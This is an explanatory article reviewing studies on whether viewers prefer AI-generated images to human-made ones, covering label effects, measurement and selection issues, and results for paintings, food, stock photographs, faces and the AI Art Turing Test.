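# Do people prefer AI-generated images to human-made ones? What studies find about choice, labels and aversion

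## What is being compared and how preference is measured

An AI-generated image is a picture that a generative model produces, usually from a written prompt, rather than one that a person photographed, drew or painted. Many of these models are diffusion models. Developers train them by adding increasing amounts of random noise to existing pictures, and the models learn to remove it. To make a new picture, a diffusion model starts from noise and removes it step by step, while a component that links words to images guides the result towards the prompt. For *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) used DALL·E 2, a diffusion model that OpenAI released in 2022, with prompts such as "Paul Cezanne style still life painting". The model returns several pictures for each prompt, and the user keeps whichever seem best.

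Platforms that must decide whether to admit, label or hide AI-generated images need to know whether viewers dislike the images themselves or only dislike learning where they came from. Pinterest, a site for collecting and browsing pictures, added controls in October 2025 that let users filter AI content, after months of complaints, according to PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage*. Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam studied an online marketplace that allowed AI-generated art to compete with images made by people, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

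### Appeal, belief and label

A hidden-source test aims to measure the appeal of images alone, so people judge them without being told who or what made them. Van Hees and colleagues showed 127 people pairs of pictures, one human-made and one AI-generated, and asked only which they liked more. They mixed in random pairs to disguise the purpose. A separate group of 137 had to say which picture in each pair was AI-generated. Nobody could join both groups, so the people choosing which picture they liked had no reason to think about AI.

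People can still guess the source of an image when it is hidden. The believed source is the viewer's judgement, right or wrong, about whether a person or an AI made the image. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examines how this belief relates to liking. The link can arise in several ways. Someone who thinks a person painted a picture may enjoy it more for that reason, or may enjoy it first and conclude that a person must have painted it. Some quality of the picture, such as a sense of intention, could also produce both reactions.

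In a label study, viewers do not have to guess who made an image. Researchers take one image, tell some viewers that a person made it and others that an AI did, and compare the ratings. The difference is the label effect. Since both groups see the same image, its own appeal does not affect the difference, which is why *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), a pooled analysis of such studies, can treat the bias as independent of an artwork's objective qualities. For the same reason, a label study cannot show whether AI-generated pictures are more or less attractive than human-made ones. Chen and colleagues point out that it also does not show what people come to believe when nobody gives them a label.

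Label studies also differ in their baseline. Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, describe two usual designs. One compares an AI label with a human label, and the other compares a named maker with no information about the maker. The second design is harder to interpret because viewers bring their own assumptions to an unlabelled picture. Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, used unlabelled images as the control in one experiment, presuming that most participants would take them for human work. They did not check this directly, which they list as a limitation.

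### A worked example with invented ratings

Suppose viewers rate two pictures from 1 to 7, and researchers show each picture under both labels. The numbers here are invented.

| | Label: made by a person | Label: made by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made picture | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| AI-generated picture | 5.3 | 4.8 |

Within each column, where both pictures have the same label, the AI-generated picture scores 0.3 points higher. Within each row, the AI label lowers the picture's score by half a point. But when each picture has its true label, the human-made one scores higher, at 5.0 to 4.8. A newspaper could cite this one table to support "people prefer AI art", "people are biased against AI art" or "people prefer human art".

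The result of a hidden-source test depends on viewers' guesses about who made each picture. If a belief moves a rating exactly as much as a label does, and 60% of viewers think a person made the human-made picture while 40% think a person made the AI-generated one, the human-made picture averages 4.8 (60% of viewers at 5.0, 40% at 4.5) and the AI-generated picture 5.0. With true labels, the human-made picture scored 5.0 and the AI-generated one 4.8. If viewers got better at spotting AI, the AI-generated picture's hidden-source lead would shrink, and it would disappear once the gap between the two percentages reached 60 points, even if neither picture changed. Hidden-source results therefore include some of the bias against AI whenever viewers can partly tell the sources apart.

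The example also assumes that a label lowers the appeal of both pictures by the same amount, which may not be true. Testing this requires either false labels or a design that compares disclosure with silence separately for each source. *Valuing AI Art* (2024), a plan for an experiment at Newcastle University, uses the second design, without false labels. Two groups bid on AI-generated works and two on human-made works, and only one group in each pair learns the source. The researchers expected the two uninformed groups to bid about the same, because they planned to select pictures of equal value. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of disclosure, but the experiment can't show which kind of picture people would like more, because the selection removes that difference.

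### Ratings, choices, money and clicks

The most common measure is a rating scale. Participants see one picture at a time and rate it, on scales that run from 1 to 7 in some of the studies that Chen and colleagues list and from 0 to 100 in another. Many researchers ask about more than liking. Horton and colleagues had people rate how bright, colourful, complex, emotional, skilful, inspiring, expensive and likable each image was, and then combined the ratings. A combined score can fall because viewers credit a machine with less skill, even if they like the picture just as much.

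In a forced choice, people see two images and must pick one. The score is the share of pairs in which people pick the AI-generated image, and 50% means no overall preference. The task can detect preferences too slight to change a rating, but it doesn't measure how strong they are, so a picture that everybody likes very slightly better wins every time. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues (2025) ran a rating study with 250 people and a forced-choice study with 102, got conflicting results, and concluded that ratings of single pictures may not be sensitive enough. Task format cannot fully explain why findings differ, though, because van Hees and colleagues also used forced choice and found the opposite preference.

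One way to measure preference is to ask people to pick their favourite from many images. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* reports a 2024 online test in which the blog's readers judged fifty pictures and then named the one they liked best. The answers show which pictures were somebody's favourite, but a group of images can include several favourites and still be mediocre on average.

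Researchers can also measure preference by how much people are willing to pay for an image. They can ask for a hypothetical sum, and *Valuing AI Art* does so in a preliminary survey, with a list of amounts from £0 to £15 for a small print. The main experiment uses real money in a sealed-bid auction among four people, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, participants do best to bid what the print is worth to them, because a lower bid risks losing it at a price they would have paid and a higher bid risks paying too much. Participants bid on ten prints, but only one auction, drawn at random, counts.

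People can rate a work lower without being willing to pay less for it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked 654 people to assess a short story and to state what they would pay, or how much work they would do, to finish reading it. They found that the AI label lowered the assessments but not the willingness to pay or the time spent reading. The experiment used a story rather than images, but its result is a reason not to assume that lower ratings predict behaviour.

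Outside the laboratory, the usual measures are clicks and purchases. The click-through rate is the number of clicks on an advertisement divided by the number of times it was shown. It measures real behaviour, often on a very large scale, but people may click out of curiosity or interest in the product, and the rate also depends on who saw the advertisement. Purchases are stronger evidence that somebody wanted the image, but they also depend on factors such as price, search ranking and how many competing images the site offers.

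Survey answers, by contrast, measure opinions of AI art as a category. A person who says they dislike it probably has particular examples in mind, and may still love one AI-generated picture. Astral Codex Ten asked readers for both an opinion and a favourite, and even many of those who loathed AI art had picked an AI-generated favourite. These readers may have been thinking of the many bad AI pictures they see online, which the test left out, so the blog's author does not treat the mismatch as plain self-deception.

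### Effect size and the two ways of comparing

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two average ratings by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread around their average. The result is the effect size d:

d = (average A − average B) / standard deviation

If ratings in the invented example have a standard deviation of 1.25, the half-point label effect gives d = 0.4 and the AI-generated picture's 0.3-point lead gives d = 0.24. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large, although Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these benchmarks arbitrary. He recommends converting d to a more intuitive figure, the probability that a random person from one group gives a higher rating than a random person from the other. With normally distributed ratings, that probability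 is 50% when there is no difference, about 56% when d = 0.2 and about 64% when d = 0.5, so the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal even when the effect is moderate.

How d is calculated can depend on the study's design. In a between-participants study, each person sees only one condition, say only AI labels, and the standard deviation describes how much people's ratings vary. In a within-participants study, each person sees both conditions, and researchers often divide by the standard deviation of each person's difference between the two. People who rate generously do so under both labels, so these differences vary less than the ratings themselves. If the two sets of ratings in the example correlate at 0.8, the same half-point gap gives d = 0.63 instead of 0.4. Horton and colleagues' first experiment used a within-participants design, which is how an average gap of only 0.18 scale points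 could give d = 0.51.

Averaging each participant's ratings over many pictures before calculating d also removes much of the random variation, so the effect looks larger than it would for a single viewer judging a single picture. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a statistics tutorial, objects to effect sizes computed from such "embellished data". In forced-choice studies, d usually measures how far the average score lies from 50%, relative to how much scores vary between people, so comparing it with a d from a label study is not very informative.

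The two designs also put viewers in different situations. In Horton and colleagues' first experiment, each person rated 28 images, half with an AI label and half with a human one, so they could compare the two throughout. In the second, different groups saw different conditions, and several of the gaps were no longer significant. Horton and colleagues suggest that the back-to-back comparison had exaggerated the bias. That seems plausible, but it doesn't settle which design better matches how people see images in everyday life. Someone browsing a marketplace where some pictures are labelled is in something like the within-participants condition, while someone who sees one labelled picture in an article is not.

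### Which pictures enter the test

Every result of this kind depends on how the researchers select the AI images, which participants don't see. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a generator's pictures for one prompt have an average rating of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and that comparable human paintings average 5.0. A randomly chosen AI picture will score half a point lower than the paintings on average. If the researchers instead generate four pictures and keep the best, it will average about 5.3 (assuming a normal distribution), which is 0.3 higher than the paintings.

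The Astral Codex Ten test compared prestigious human works with carefully selected AI images. The author discarded AI submissions with garbled text or misshapen hands, avoided most pictures in the DALL·E "house style", and left out kinds of human art that would have been easy to identify as human. The author acknowledges that these choices make the test unrepresentative. It is a reasonable way to find out what skilled users can produce with image generators, but a poor guide to what people think of the AI pictures that fill an ordinary feed.

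Some researchers match human-made and AI-generated images in pairs to try to hold subject and style constant. Van Hees and colleagues matched 50 lesser-known paintings by famous artists with DALL·E 2 pictures in the same artists' styles. They chose both sets by hand and removed clear outliers. Matching avoids comparing a seascape with a portrait, but the choice of images still depends on the researchers' taste, and a lesser-known Monet is easier to beat than a celebrated one. The pictures were only 200 pixels square, a size at which small errors are hard to see.

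Random sampling keeps the researcher's taste out of the initial selection. *Valuing AI Art* starts with 100 human-made images drawn at random from a public-domain collection and 100 that the researchers make with the generator Midjourney. They then use one survey to keep only images for which the average guess about the source is close to fifty-fifty, and another to pick ten of each kind with similar hypothetical prices. The remaining images suit a study of disclosure, but they no longer represent either kind of art.

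The number of pictures also matters. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) compared aesthetic ratings of two AI-generated and two human-made pictures, so few that swapping one could change the result. Recruiting more participants would make the ratings of those four pictures more precise but would not show how people rate other pictures. To draw conclusions about AI-generated images in general, a study needs many of them and an analysis that treats both the images and the participants as samples from larger populations.

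## Which images people choose when the source is hidden

### Paintings

When van Hees and colleagues showed people 50 matched pairs of paintings without naming the makers, participants chose the AI-generated painting more often than the human-made one. The 127 participants were students at Western Sydney University with an average age of 22, and the pairs covered Baroque, Romantic, Impressionist and Post-Impressionist styles. If participants' scores follow a normal distribution, the effect size of d = 0.48 means that about two in three chose the AI-generated painting more often than not.

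In the separate detection experiment, people identified the AI-generated picture in each pair somewhat better than chance (d = 0.31). The AI-generated pictures that did best in the preference experiment also tended to be the easiest to spot (r = 0.42 across the 50 pairs). Differences in brightness, contrast and entropy (how unpredictable the pixel values are) did not explain this link. Van Hees and colleagues suggest that some visible features make AI-generated pictures both more recognisable and more appealing. But the link could also come from the human paintings. If a painting looks rough or faded at 200 pixels square, viewers may like it less and also correctly guess that a person made it.

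Participants' interest in and knowledge of art did not predict their choices. But on average they rated their knowledge of art history at only about 30 out of 100, so the experiments can't show how experts would choose.

Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, found a much larger gap. They asked 201 adults in the UK to rate 40 pictures, 20 by human artists and 20 that the researchers made with Midjourney 4. The AI-generated pictures scored an average of 59.2 for liking, against 47.3 for the human-made ones, and also evoked more positive emotion, at 52.2 against 42.3.

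These participants knew that AI might have made some of the pictures, because they also had to guess the source of each one. On a scale from 0 (most likely human) to 100 (most likely AI), their guesses averaged 41.7 for the AI-generated pictures and 43.3 for the human-made ones. Because they suspected both kinds about equally, a bias against AI could have had little effect on the difference in how much they liked them.

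The published effect size for liking is d = 1.48, calculated within participants, which gives a larger figure. Dividing the 11.9-point gap by the spread of participants' average ratings, about 13 points, gives d = 0.92, which is still large.

Forty pictures is a small sample, so variation between pictures could affect the results. The 1.6-point difference in source guesses is statistically significant (p = 0.04) in a test that treats only the participants as a sample. Grassini and Koivisto also ran a mixed model, a type of regression that can allow for variation between pictures, and there the same difference has a standard error of 3.13 points and is not significant (p = 0.605). If liking varies between pictures about as much as the guesses do, the gap in liking is almost four standard errors wide, too large to attribute to chance. It could still come from the way the researchers chose the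 two sets.

The researchers chose the AI and human images differently. They repeated each Midjourney prompt until the result was acceptable, discarding pictures with distorted figures. They took the human art from Google image searches for copyright-free works, without considering its aesthetic qualities, and cropped it to Midjourney's square format. They also added visual noise to even out the image quality, because photographs and scans of canvases look duller than images made for a screen. They warn in the paper that this is not a fair comparison. In Science Norway's *People liked AI art*, Grassini said of the preference for AI, "I wouldn't take this result too seriously," because the researchers may have picked less appealing human works without meaning to. He also suspects that familiarity plays a part. In his unpublished data, people are more likely to think they have seen an AI-generated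 picture before than an unknown human work.

Other studies found no AI advantage. The 46 Polish master's students in Gajewska's test rated her two AI-generated and two human-made pictures similarly. Jacobs and colleagues found no reliable preference in their rating study, but people in their forced-choice study liked and valued the human-made art more.

### Why the art studies disagree

Jacobs and colleagues may be right that a rating scale was not sensitive enough for their own pictures, since their forced-choice study found a preference that their larger rating study did not. But a more sensitive task should make a preference easier to detect without reversing it, and Grassini and Koivisto found a clear preference for AI images with a rating scale.

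Forced choice could also affect the results by making AI-generated pictures easier to spot. A viewer who suspects that one of two pictures is AI-generated can choose the other, while a viewer who sees one picture at a time has less evidence to judge by. Van Hees and colleagues did not tell participants in their preference experiment that AI was involved, so few of them would have chosen on this basis. Researchers could test this conjecture with a forced-choice experiment in which they tell half the participants beforehand that some of the pictures are AI-generated.

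Style explains little of the conflict. In Grassini and Koivisto's study, the AI-generated pictures did better in all five styles: Impressionism, Expressionism, Cubism, abstract art and traditional Japanese art. Still, a prompt such as "Impressionism landscape, painting" is a request for a typical example of a style, which a generator trained on huge numbers of pictures should produce well. Small digital copies also hide the texture of paint, as van Hees and colleagues acknowledge, so people might choose differently in a gallery.

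Both preferences for AI images appeared with 2022 systems, DALL·E 2 and Midjourney v4, so the age of the generators does not explain the results either. Mistakes in these systems' images are easier to find than those in images from later models. If technical quality determined which images people chose, images from these older systems should have lost to the human-made ones.

The choice of pictures better explains the preference for AI images. Both teams that found this preference had removed failed AI images and compared the rest with lesser-known human works. Van Hees and colleagues concede that leaving out famous paintings may have favoured the AI images. They also say that their results reflect the best that image generators can do, not their typical output.

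Modest selection of images could produce gaps of this size. If the average ratings of individual pictures have a standard deviation of 12 points, keeping the best of every four AI images raises the AI average by about 12 points, which is the entire gap Grassini and Koivisto found. By their description, they did not select that strictly, but a weak set of human works would have the same effect as a strong set of AI images.

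The AI advantage seems to shrink when the human-made images are stronger. Gajewska compared two AI-generated pictures, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* and the DALL·E 2 image *Dino party*, with a detailed gallery interior by the seventeenth-century Flemish painter Willem van Haecht and a work by the digital artist Mike Winkelmann, and the result was a tie. Four pictures can't establish much, but the much larger AI Art Turing Test, which also used prestigious human works, had a fairly even result too. In that test, 52% of the pictures were AI-generated, and according to *Beauty Is Human*, 47% of the respondents most hostile to AI art and 60% of the most favourable chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite.

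### Food photographs

Photographs allow closer matching, because a generator can imitate the subject and composition of a particular picture. In *Assessing the visual appeal of real/AI-generated food images*, Califano and Spence (2024) took 15 photographs of foods ranging from boiled potatoes to chocolate milkshake from copyright-free databases. They uploaded each to ChatGPT with the instruction "Replicate this photo". ChatGPT wrote a description, and the image generator DALL·E 3 made a picture from it.

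They then asked 297 people in the UK to rate how appetising each food looked, from 1 to 9. One group of 90 saw no labels and another of 87 saw correct ones. The remaining 120 saw reversed labels, which presented the AI-generated images as real and the photographs as AI-generated. The averages below are calculated from the coefficients of Califano and Spence's statistical model.

| Labels | Real photographs | AI-generated images | AI lead |
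|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 5.7 | +0.3 |
| Correct | 6.0 | 5.8 | −0.2 |
| Reversed | 5.6 | 6.2 | +0.6 |

Without labels, people found the AI-generated food more appetising. With correct labels, the difference was no longer statistically significant, except that people preferred the real versions of ultra-processed foods such as fries and carrot cake. Swapping the labels roughly doubled the unlabelled lead of the AI-generated food.

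Comparing the two labelled groups separates the effect of the picture from that of the label. The AI-generated images have the less attractive label when the labels are correct and the more attractive one when they are reversed, but their own appeal is the same in both groups. If the two effects add up, that appeal adds 0.2 points (half the sum of the two leads), and being called real instead of AI-generated adds 0.4 points (half the difference between them).

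Califano and Spence conclude that the appeal of the AI-generated images seemed to outweigh the harm of disclosure, because the AI label did not lower these images' scores below the unlabelled level. The main change was that photographs scored higher when people knew they were real. This matters little to a restaurant whose menu has only AI-generated pictures, but where customers can compare labelled images of both kinds, the label has about twice the effect of the picture. The comparison with the unlabelled group is less reliable than comparisons within a group, since one group may rate more generously than the other.

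The AI-generated images did well without labels even though they were fairly easy to recognise. In a separate test, people who saw the pictures side by side picked out the AI-generated one about 80% of the time. Another group, who saw one image at a time, recognised 73% of the AI-generated ones, which fits the idea that AI images are easier to spot side by side. Many participants said they had looked for images that seemed "too perfect". Califano and Spence note that the AI images looked somewhat glossier, with warmer and more even lighting, and showed a bigger portion of fries. Professional food photographers use some of the same techniques, so people might have preferred good advertising photographs to DALL·E 3's images.

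More recent evidence is less favourable to AI-generated images of food. In *AI-generated food stimuli match real counterparts in perceived healthiness and calorie content* (2026), 87 people rated 60 pairs of AI-generated and real food pictures. They found the AI versions less realistic and were less willing to eat the food shown, although they judged it equally healthy and equally high in calories. According to UkrAgroConsult's *AI-generated food images cause anxiety*, participants in a study for the journal *Appetite* found AI-generated food images less appealing and more unsettling than photographs or cartoons. The researchers suspect the cause is food neophobia, a wariness of unfamiliar food.

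The comparison pictures may explain part of this reversal. The photographs in the 2026 experiment came from a set already validated for food research, and the pairs were balanced for calories and flavour. The experiment also asked a different question, about willingness to eat the food, and food can look appetising in a picture without seeming like something a person would actually eat. Realism appears to matter, because the more realistic an AI version looked relative to its real counterpart, the more willing people were to eat it.

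### Stock photographs

People also judged AI-generated images less realistic than human-made ones in a test with a wider range of subject matter. For *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images* (2025), Velásquez-Salamanca, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez showed 161 people portraits, landscapes, everyday scenes and close-ups of objects. Eight of the images came from the stock library Freepik, and the researchers made the other 24 with Midjourney, DALL·E 3 and Adobe Firefly in March 2024.

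On five-point scales, the stock images averaged 4.22 for realism and 4.20 for credibility, while the AI-generated ones averaged 3.58 and 3.53. Ratings of the AI-generated images also varied more, so some of them probably looked as real as the stock photographs. The researchers did not ask which images people liked. Califano and Spence's AI-generated food was easy to recognise and still looked more appetising, so people could find an image more appealing even if it looks less realistic.

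Viewers' suspicions may have affected these scores. Participants were asked whether each image was made with AI at the same time as they rated its realism and credibility, and someone who has just answered "made with AI" is unlikely to call the same image completely realistic. They mistook AI-generated images for human work 39% of the time, and stock images for AI-generated ones 22% of the time.

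The matching was also loose. For one portrait, the researchers searched the stock library for a smiling Latina woman but asked the generators for a smiling white woman with long dark hair. The study also included only eight human-made pictures, all of which had already passed whatever selection the commercial library applies.

The paper compares people who work in visual fields with those who do not, but its figures are inconsistent. The average realism score for AI-generated images is given as 3.58 overall, but 3.5 among visual professionals and 3.3 among everyone else. An overall average cannot be higher than both group averages. Stock images scored higher on realism and credibility in both groups, so the main result probably holds, but the differences between professionals and others are unreliable.

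### Faces

The evidence on faces is more recent and more consistent. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2, Midjourney v8 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. They requested images of people, such as a Korean female lawyer facing the camera, without mentioning looks. They did not select the best results, and kept even cartoon-like ones.

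They then had 550 adults in the United States rate 1,374 generated and photographed faces for attractiveness, from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10. Faces from each of the 23 generators with at least ten rated images averaged higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. The generated faces were rated higher among both men and women and in each of six broad racial and ethnic categories.

Newer models still have this advantage. Midjourney's lead over the photographs grew from 0.97 points in version 6 to 1.57 in version 7 and 1.62 in version 8. OpenAI's lead fell from 2.06 points with GPT Image 1.5 to 1.81 with GPT Image 2.

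Alvero and colleagues also scored the faces with software trained to predict attractiveness. By this measure, the synthetic faces' lead over the photographs shrank with newer releases of image generators. It disappeared or reversed for Nano Banana Pro and two other recent commercial systems, although human raters still found their faces more attractive than the photographs. The software's scores correlate only moderately with human ratings (r = 0.48 to 0.61), so the human ratings are better evidence of what people find attractive. The researchers suggest that software trained on real photographs may miss some of what makes newer synthetic faces appealing, but they did not test this.

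The photographs came from a pool of six research collections, and more than three quarters of the pool came from FairFace, a dataset designed to be balanced by race, gender and age. Most people in such collections were not chosen for their looks. Alvero and colleagues also used two of their automated measures to compare the generated faces with profile photographs of professional fashion models. The models scored higher on average, by 0.85 and 0.60 standard deviations, though 23% of the generated faces scored above the median model. The true gap may be smaller, because the software seems to underrate faces from the newest generators.

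Hair, clothes and flattering light cannot fully explain the appeal of AI-generated faces. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) matched 32 AI-generated faces to 32 real ones by age, colouring and facial structure. They converted the images to greyscale and cropped them to an oval without hair or accessories. The 54 participants still rated the AI-generated faces more attractive (4.58 against 3.55 on a seven-point scale). In a later task, the same people correctly told AI-generated faces from real ones about 65% of the time, and two thirds of them said they had relied on skin texture and other surface cues. Smooth skin may well make a face more attractive while also making people suspect that it is AI-generated.

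In *Comparing Facial Attractiveness and Professional Acceptance*, Tirkkonen, Gasparello and colleagues found that people rated AI-generated images of the results of orthodontic (teeth-straightening) treatment as more attractive than photographs of real patients after treatment. Laypeople gave the highest scores. Sulimani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 223 people rated AI-generated faces as 7.7% more trustworthy than real ones.

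Showing real and AI-generated faces in one test may exaggerate the difference. In a hiring experiment with 570 people, Alvero and colleagues mixed profiles of real job candidates with profiles showing AI-generated faces chosen for being highly attractive. Participants advanced 72.5% of the real candidates to an interview, compared with 77.4% when the other profiles also showed real, unedited faces. Using retouched photographs of real people in the other profiles had no such effect, although the retouching was mild.

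That experiment measured hiring decisions, not attractiveness, but older psychology experiments found that people judge faces as less attractive after seeing very attractive ones. If this also happens in rating studies, some of the AI faces' lead comes from people rating the photographs lower. A study that showed each participant only one kind of face could measure how much of the lead this explains.

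### Where AI images win and how far selection explains it

| Kind of image | How the AI version did | What it competed with |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | Won twice, tied once, lost once in a forced choice | Mostly lesser-known works in the two studies where it won |
| Food | Looked more appetising in 2023 tests; made people less willing to eat in newer ones | Free stock photographs, then validated research pictures |
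| Stock photographs | Lost on realism and credibility; nobody measured liking | Images from a commercial library |
| Faces | Won on attractiveness | Research photographs and orthodontic patients |

For paintings, selection could explain the entire AI advantage. The researchers removed failed AI images and avoided famous human works, and moderate selection alone could produce the gaps they found. Jacobs and colleagues found the opposite result, which further weakens the case for a general preference for AI art. These studies do show that a patient person with a 2022 generator could make pictures that ordinary viewers liked at least as much as minor works by well-known painters.

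The results for food images are less clear. Califano and Spence's AI images imitated particular photographs, so a better choice of subject can't explain why they scored higher. But their lead was only 0.3 points on a nine-point scale, small enough that better photographs could reverse it.

In the largest study of faces, nobody picked out the best AI images, yet the faces from every generator with enough rated images were still rated more attractive than the photographs. Any selection effect could only have come from the photographs, which showed mostly ordinary people. This suggests that image generators make people better-looking than average by default, though probably not as good-looking as professional models. Attractiveness is also a judgement about the person in the picture, so a viewer can find an AI face beautiful and still prefer a photograph of somebody real.

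People who publish AI-generated images also select them, so selection is not only a flaw in these experiments. Someone can generate a dozen images in a few minutes and post the best, which a painter can't do with finished canvases. Comparing selected AI images with typical human work may therefore be closer to what people see online than comparing random samples of each, at least when the person posting has taken some care.

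## How liking an image goes with believing a person made it

When a study hides who or what made each image, viewers' guesses about the source can still affect the results. The accuracy of those guesses depends heavily on which generator made the images.

### How well people recognise AI-generated images

Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults identify images from early Midjourney models as AI-generated about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure is 54%. The research group Epoch AI published both numbers.

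In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) found large differences in how often people recognised images from different generators, even generators of about the same age. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer disputes, such as cracked screens, spoiled food and dented cars, and had six generators imitate each one. They kept the first valid image, so selection can't have made the AI-generated images harder to spot. The 136 participants recognised 93% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus as AI-generated and 83% of those from Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but only 52.5% from GPT-Image-1.5, 51% from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. All six generators date from 2025, and images from newer ones may be even harder to recognise.

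Tan and colleagues describe the scores for Flux-2-Max and Gemini-3-Pro-Image as indistinguishable from chance, which is true if chance means 50%. However, participants called only 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic. Someone who saw no difference would call both kinds synthetic equally often, but participants called the Gemini images synthetic about 13 percentage points more often than the real photographs, so they had some ability to pick them out. Similarly, the 54% that Das reports amounts to guessing only if people also call about half of real photographs synthetic.

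One generator's landscapes, buildings and interiors passed for photographs even more often. In April 2025, Högemann, Betke and Thomas showed 104 German-speaking adults 25 photographs from free stock libraries and 25 AI-generated images (*What you see is not what you get anymore*). Participants recognised 63.7% of the AI-generated images overall, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. The 29% figure comes from only five images, which the researchers selected by hand. When participants explained their suspicions, they often described images from newer models as "too perfect".

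People do much better in some tests with portraits. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, had 1,664 adults judge real faces and versions of them made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and the average score was 85.2%. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, attribute this partly to the narrow task, which used only single faces and two generators. They also suggest that people may be learning to recognise AI images from seeing so many. Practising on four portraits with feedback may also have helped participants. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties.

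But in a large Northwestern University experiment with older generators, participants found simple portraits harder to classify as real or AI-generated than group photographs, where the generator has more chances to make a mistake. According to Kellogg Insight, participants correctly identified 76% of the AI-generated images and 74% of the real photographs. Some caught only 32% of the AI-generated images, while others caught all of them.

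Training can help people tell AI-generated images from real ones, although the benefit may come from trusting real pictures more. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), US government analysts judged images before and after a 30-minute lesson with seven real and 50 AI-generated examples. They improved mainly on real images, where their accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 27.7, so the true gain could be tiny or very large.

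### The AI Art Turing Test

Most viewers have only a partial idea of where an image came from. The largest dataset on how their guesses relate to what they like comes from the AI Art Turing Test, which Scott Alexander ran on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in autumn 2024. The 11,123 respondents first judged the sources of 50 pictures and were then asked for a favourite.

Alexander chose pictures in four styles: digital, abstract or modern, nineteenth-century, and Renaissance or earlier. The 24 human-made works ranged from a fifteenth-century panel of Saint Anthony to paintings by Gauguin, Basquiat and Hockney, along with digital illustrations from sites such as DeviantArt. Readers sent in most of the 26 AI-generated pictures after Alexander asked for good examples. He had planned to use 40 pictures, but expanded the test because so many of the submissions were strong. He left out human art that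 was too easy to identify, such as works with readable text or complicated wrestling-like poses, which generators handled badly at the time.

Respondents got 60.6% of the pictures right on average. They mistook 42% of the AI-generated pictures for human work and correctly identified 63% of the human-made ones. Many of the mistakes came from judging by style. Alexander had warned that every style contained both kinds, but respondents guessed as if 75% of the nineteenth-century pictures and only 31% of the digital ones were human-made. Most respondents took the AI-generated Impressionist pictures for human work, while a narrow majority thought the only real Impressionist painting in the test, a village scene by Gauguin, was AI-generated.

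Professional artists scored 66%, and professional artists who hated AI art scored 68%. Alexander particularly liked *Ancient Gate*, an AI-generated picture of a ruined gateway. A digital artist who tried an early version of the test told him that the details gave it away, because details in real pictures have a logic to them, while this gateway had ornaments that didn't look like anything and arches that trailed off. Only 9% of respondents thought a person had made the picture, but 327 named it as their favourite.

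AI-generated pictures made up 55.6% of favourites, compared with 52.2% of the other pictures that the same people judged. This small lead depends on one person's work. Alexander lists a reader, Jack Galler, as the maker of eight of the 26 AI pictures, including *Riverside Cafe*, the overall favourite. Those eight received almost half of the votes for AI-generated favourites, according to the vote counts in Chen and colleagues' reanalysis. Without Galler's pictures and the people who voted for them, AI-generated pictures would make up 43% of the test and 39% of the favourites.

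This does not show that people preferred human art, because removing the most popular maker from one side is bound to lower that side's share. But the maker mattered far more than whether a picture was human-made or AI-generated. Galler's pictures averaged 313 votes each, compared with 170 for the human-made works and 82 for the nine pictures by Ryan Wise, another reader.

The writer Max Read objects that the quiz measures how people react to a series of JPEGs without context, not how they react to art, and Lantz agrees in *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*. This is a good reason not to conclude that Galler's work is better than Gauguin's. The objection matters less for how people react to pictures online, where context is often missing.

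### Favourites and the believed source

Respondents thought a person had made their favourite picture 76.6% of the time, while other respondents thought this of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues calculated these figures from the 9,152 respondents who named a favourite and had also judged its source.

A raw comparison like this could mislead, because some people call most pictures human-made and some pictures look human-made to almost everyone. Chen and colleagues therefore used a regression with fixed effects for respondents and pictures, which accounts for how often each respondent answers "human" and how often people in general give that answer for each picture. The regression estimates how much more likely a respondent is to answer "human" when the picture is their favourite. For example, if 55% of people think a person made a certain picture, and a respondent answers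 "human" about as often as everyone else, the model predicts a 55% chance that they will call it human-made, or about 77% if it is their favourite.

The estimated difference is 22.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19.6 to 24.6 after allowing for variation between pictures. The difference was positive for all 50 pictures. Even for *Ancient Gate*, 22% of the people who chose it as their favourite believed that a person had made it, compared with 9% of everyone else.

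People judged their favourites to be human-made more often than other pictures, and the difference was almost the same for AI-generated favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4 points). If people simply loved good human paintings and recognised them, the difference would appear only for human-made favourites. Liking a picture didn't help people work out who made it, because they were about 21 points more accurate on human-made favourites than on other human-made pictures, but about 21 points less accurate on AI-generated favourites than on other AI-generated pictures.

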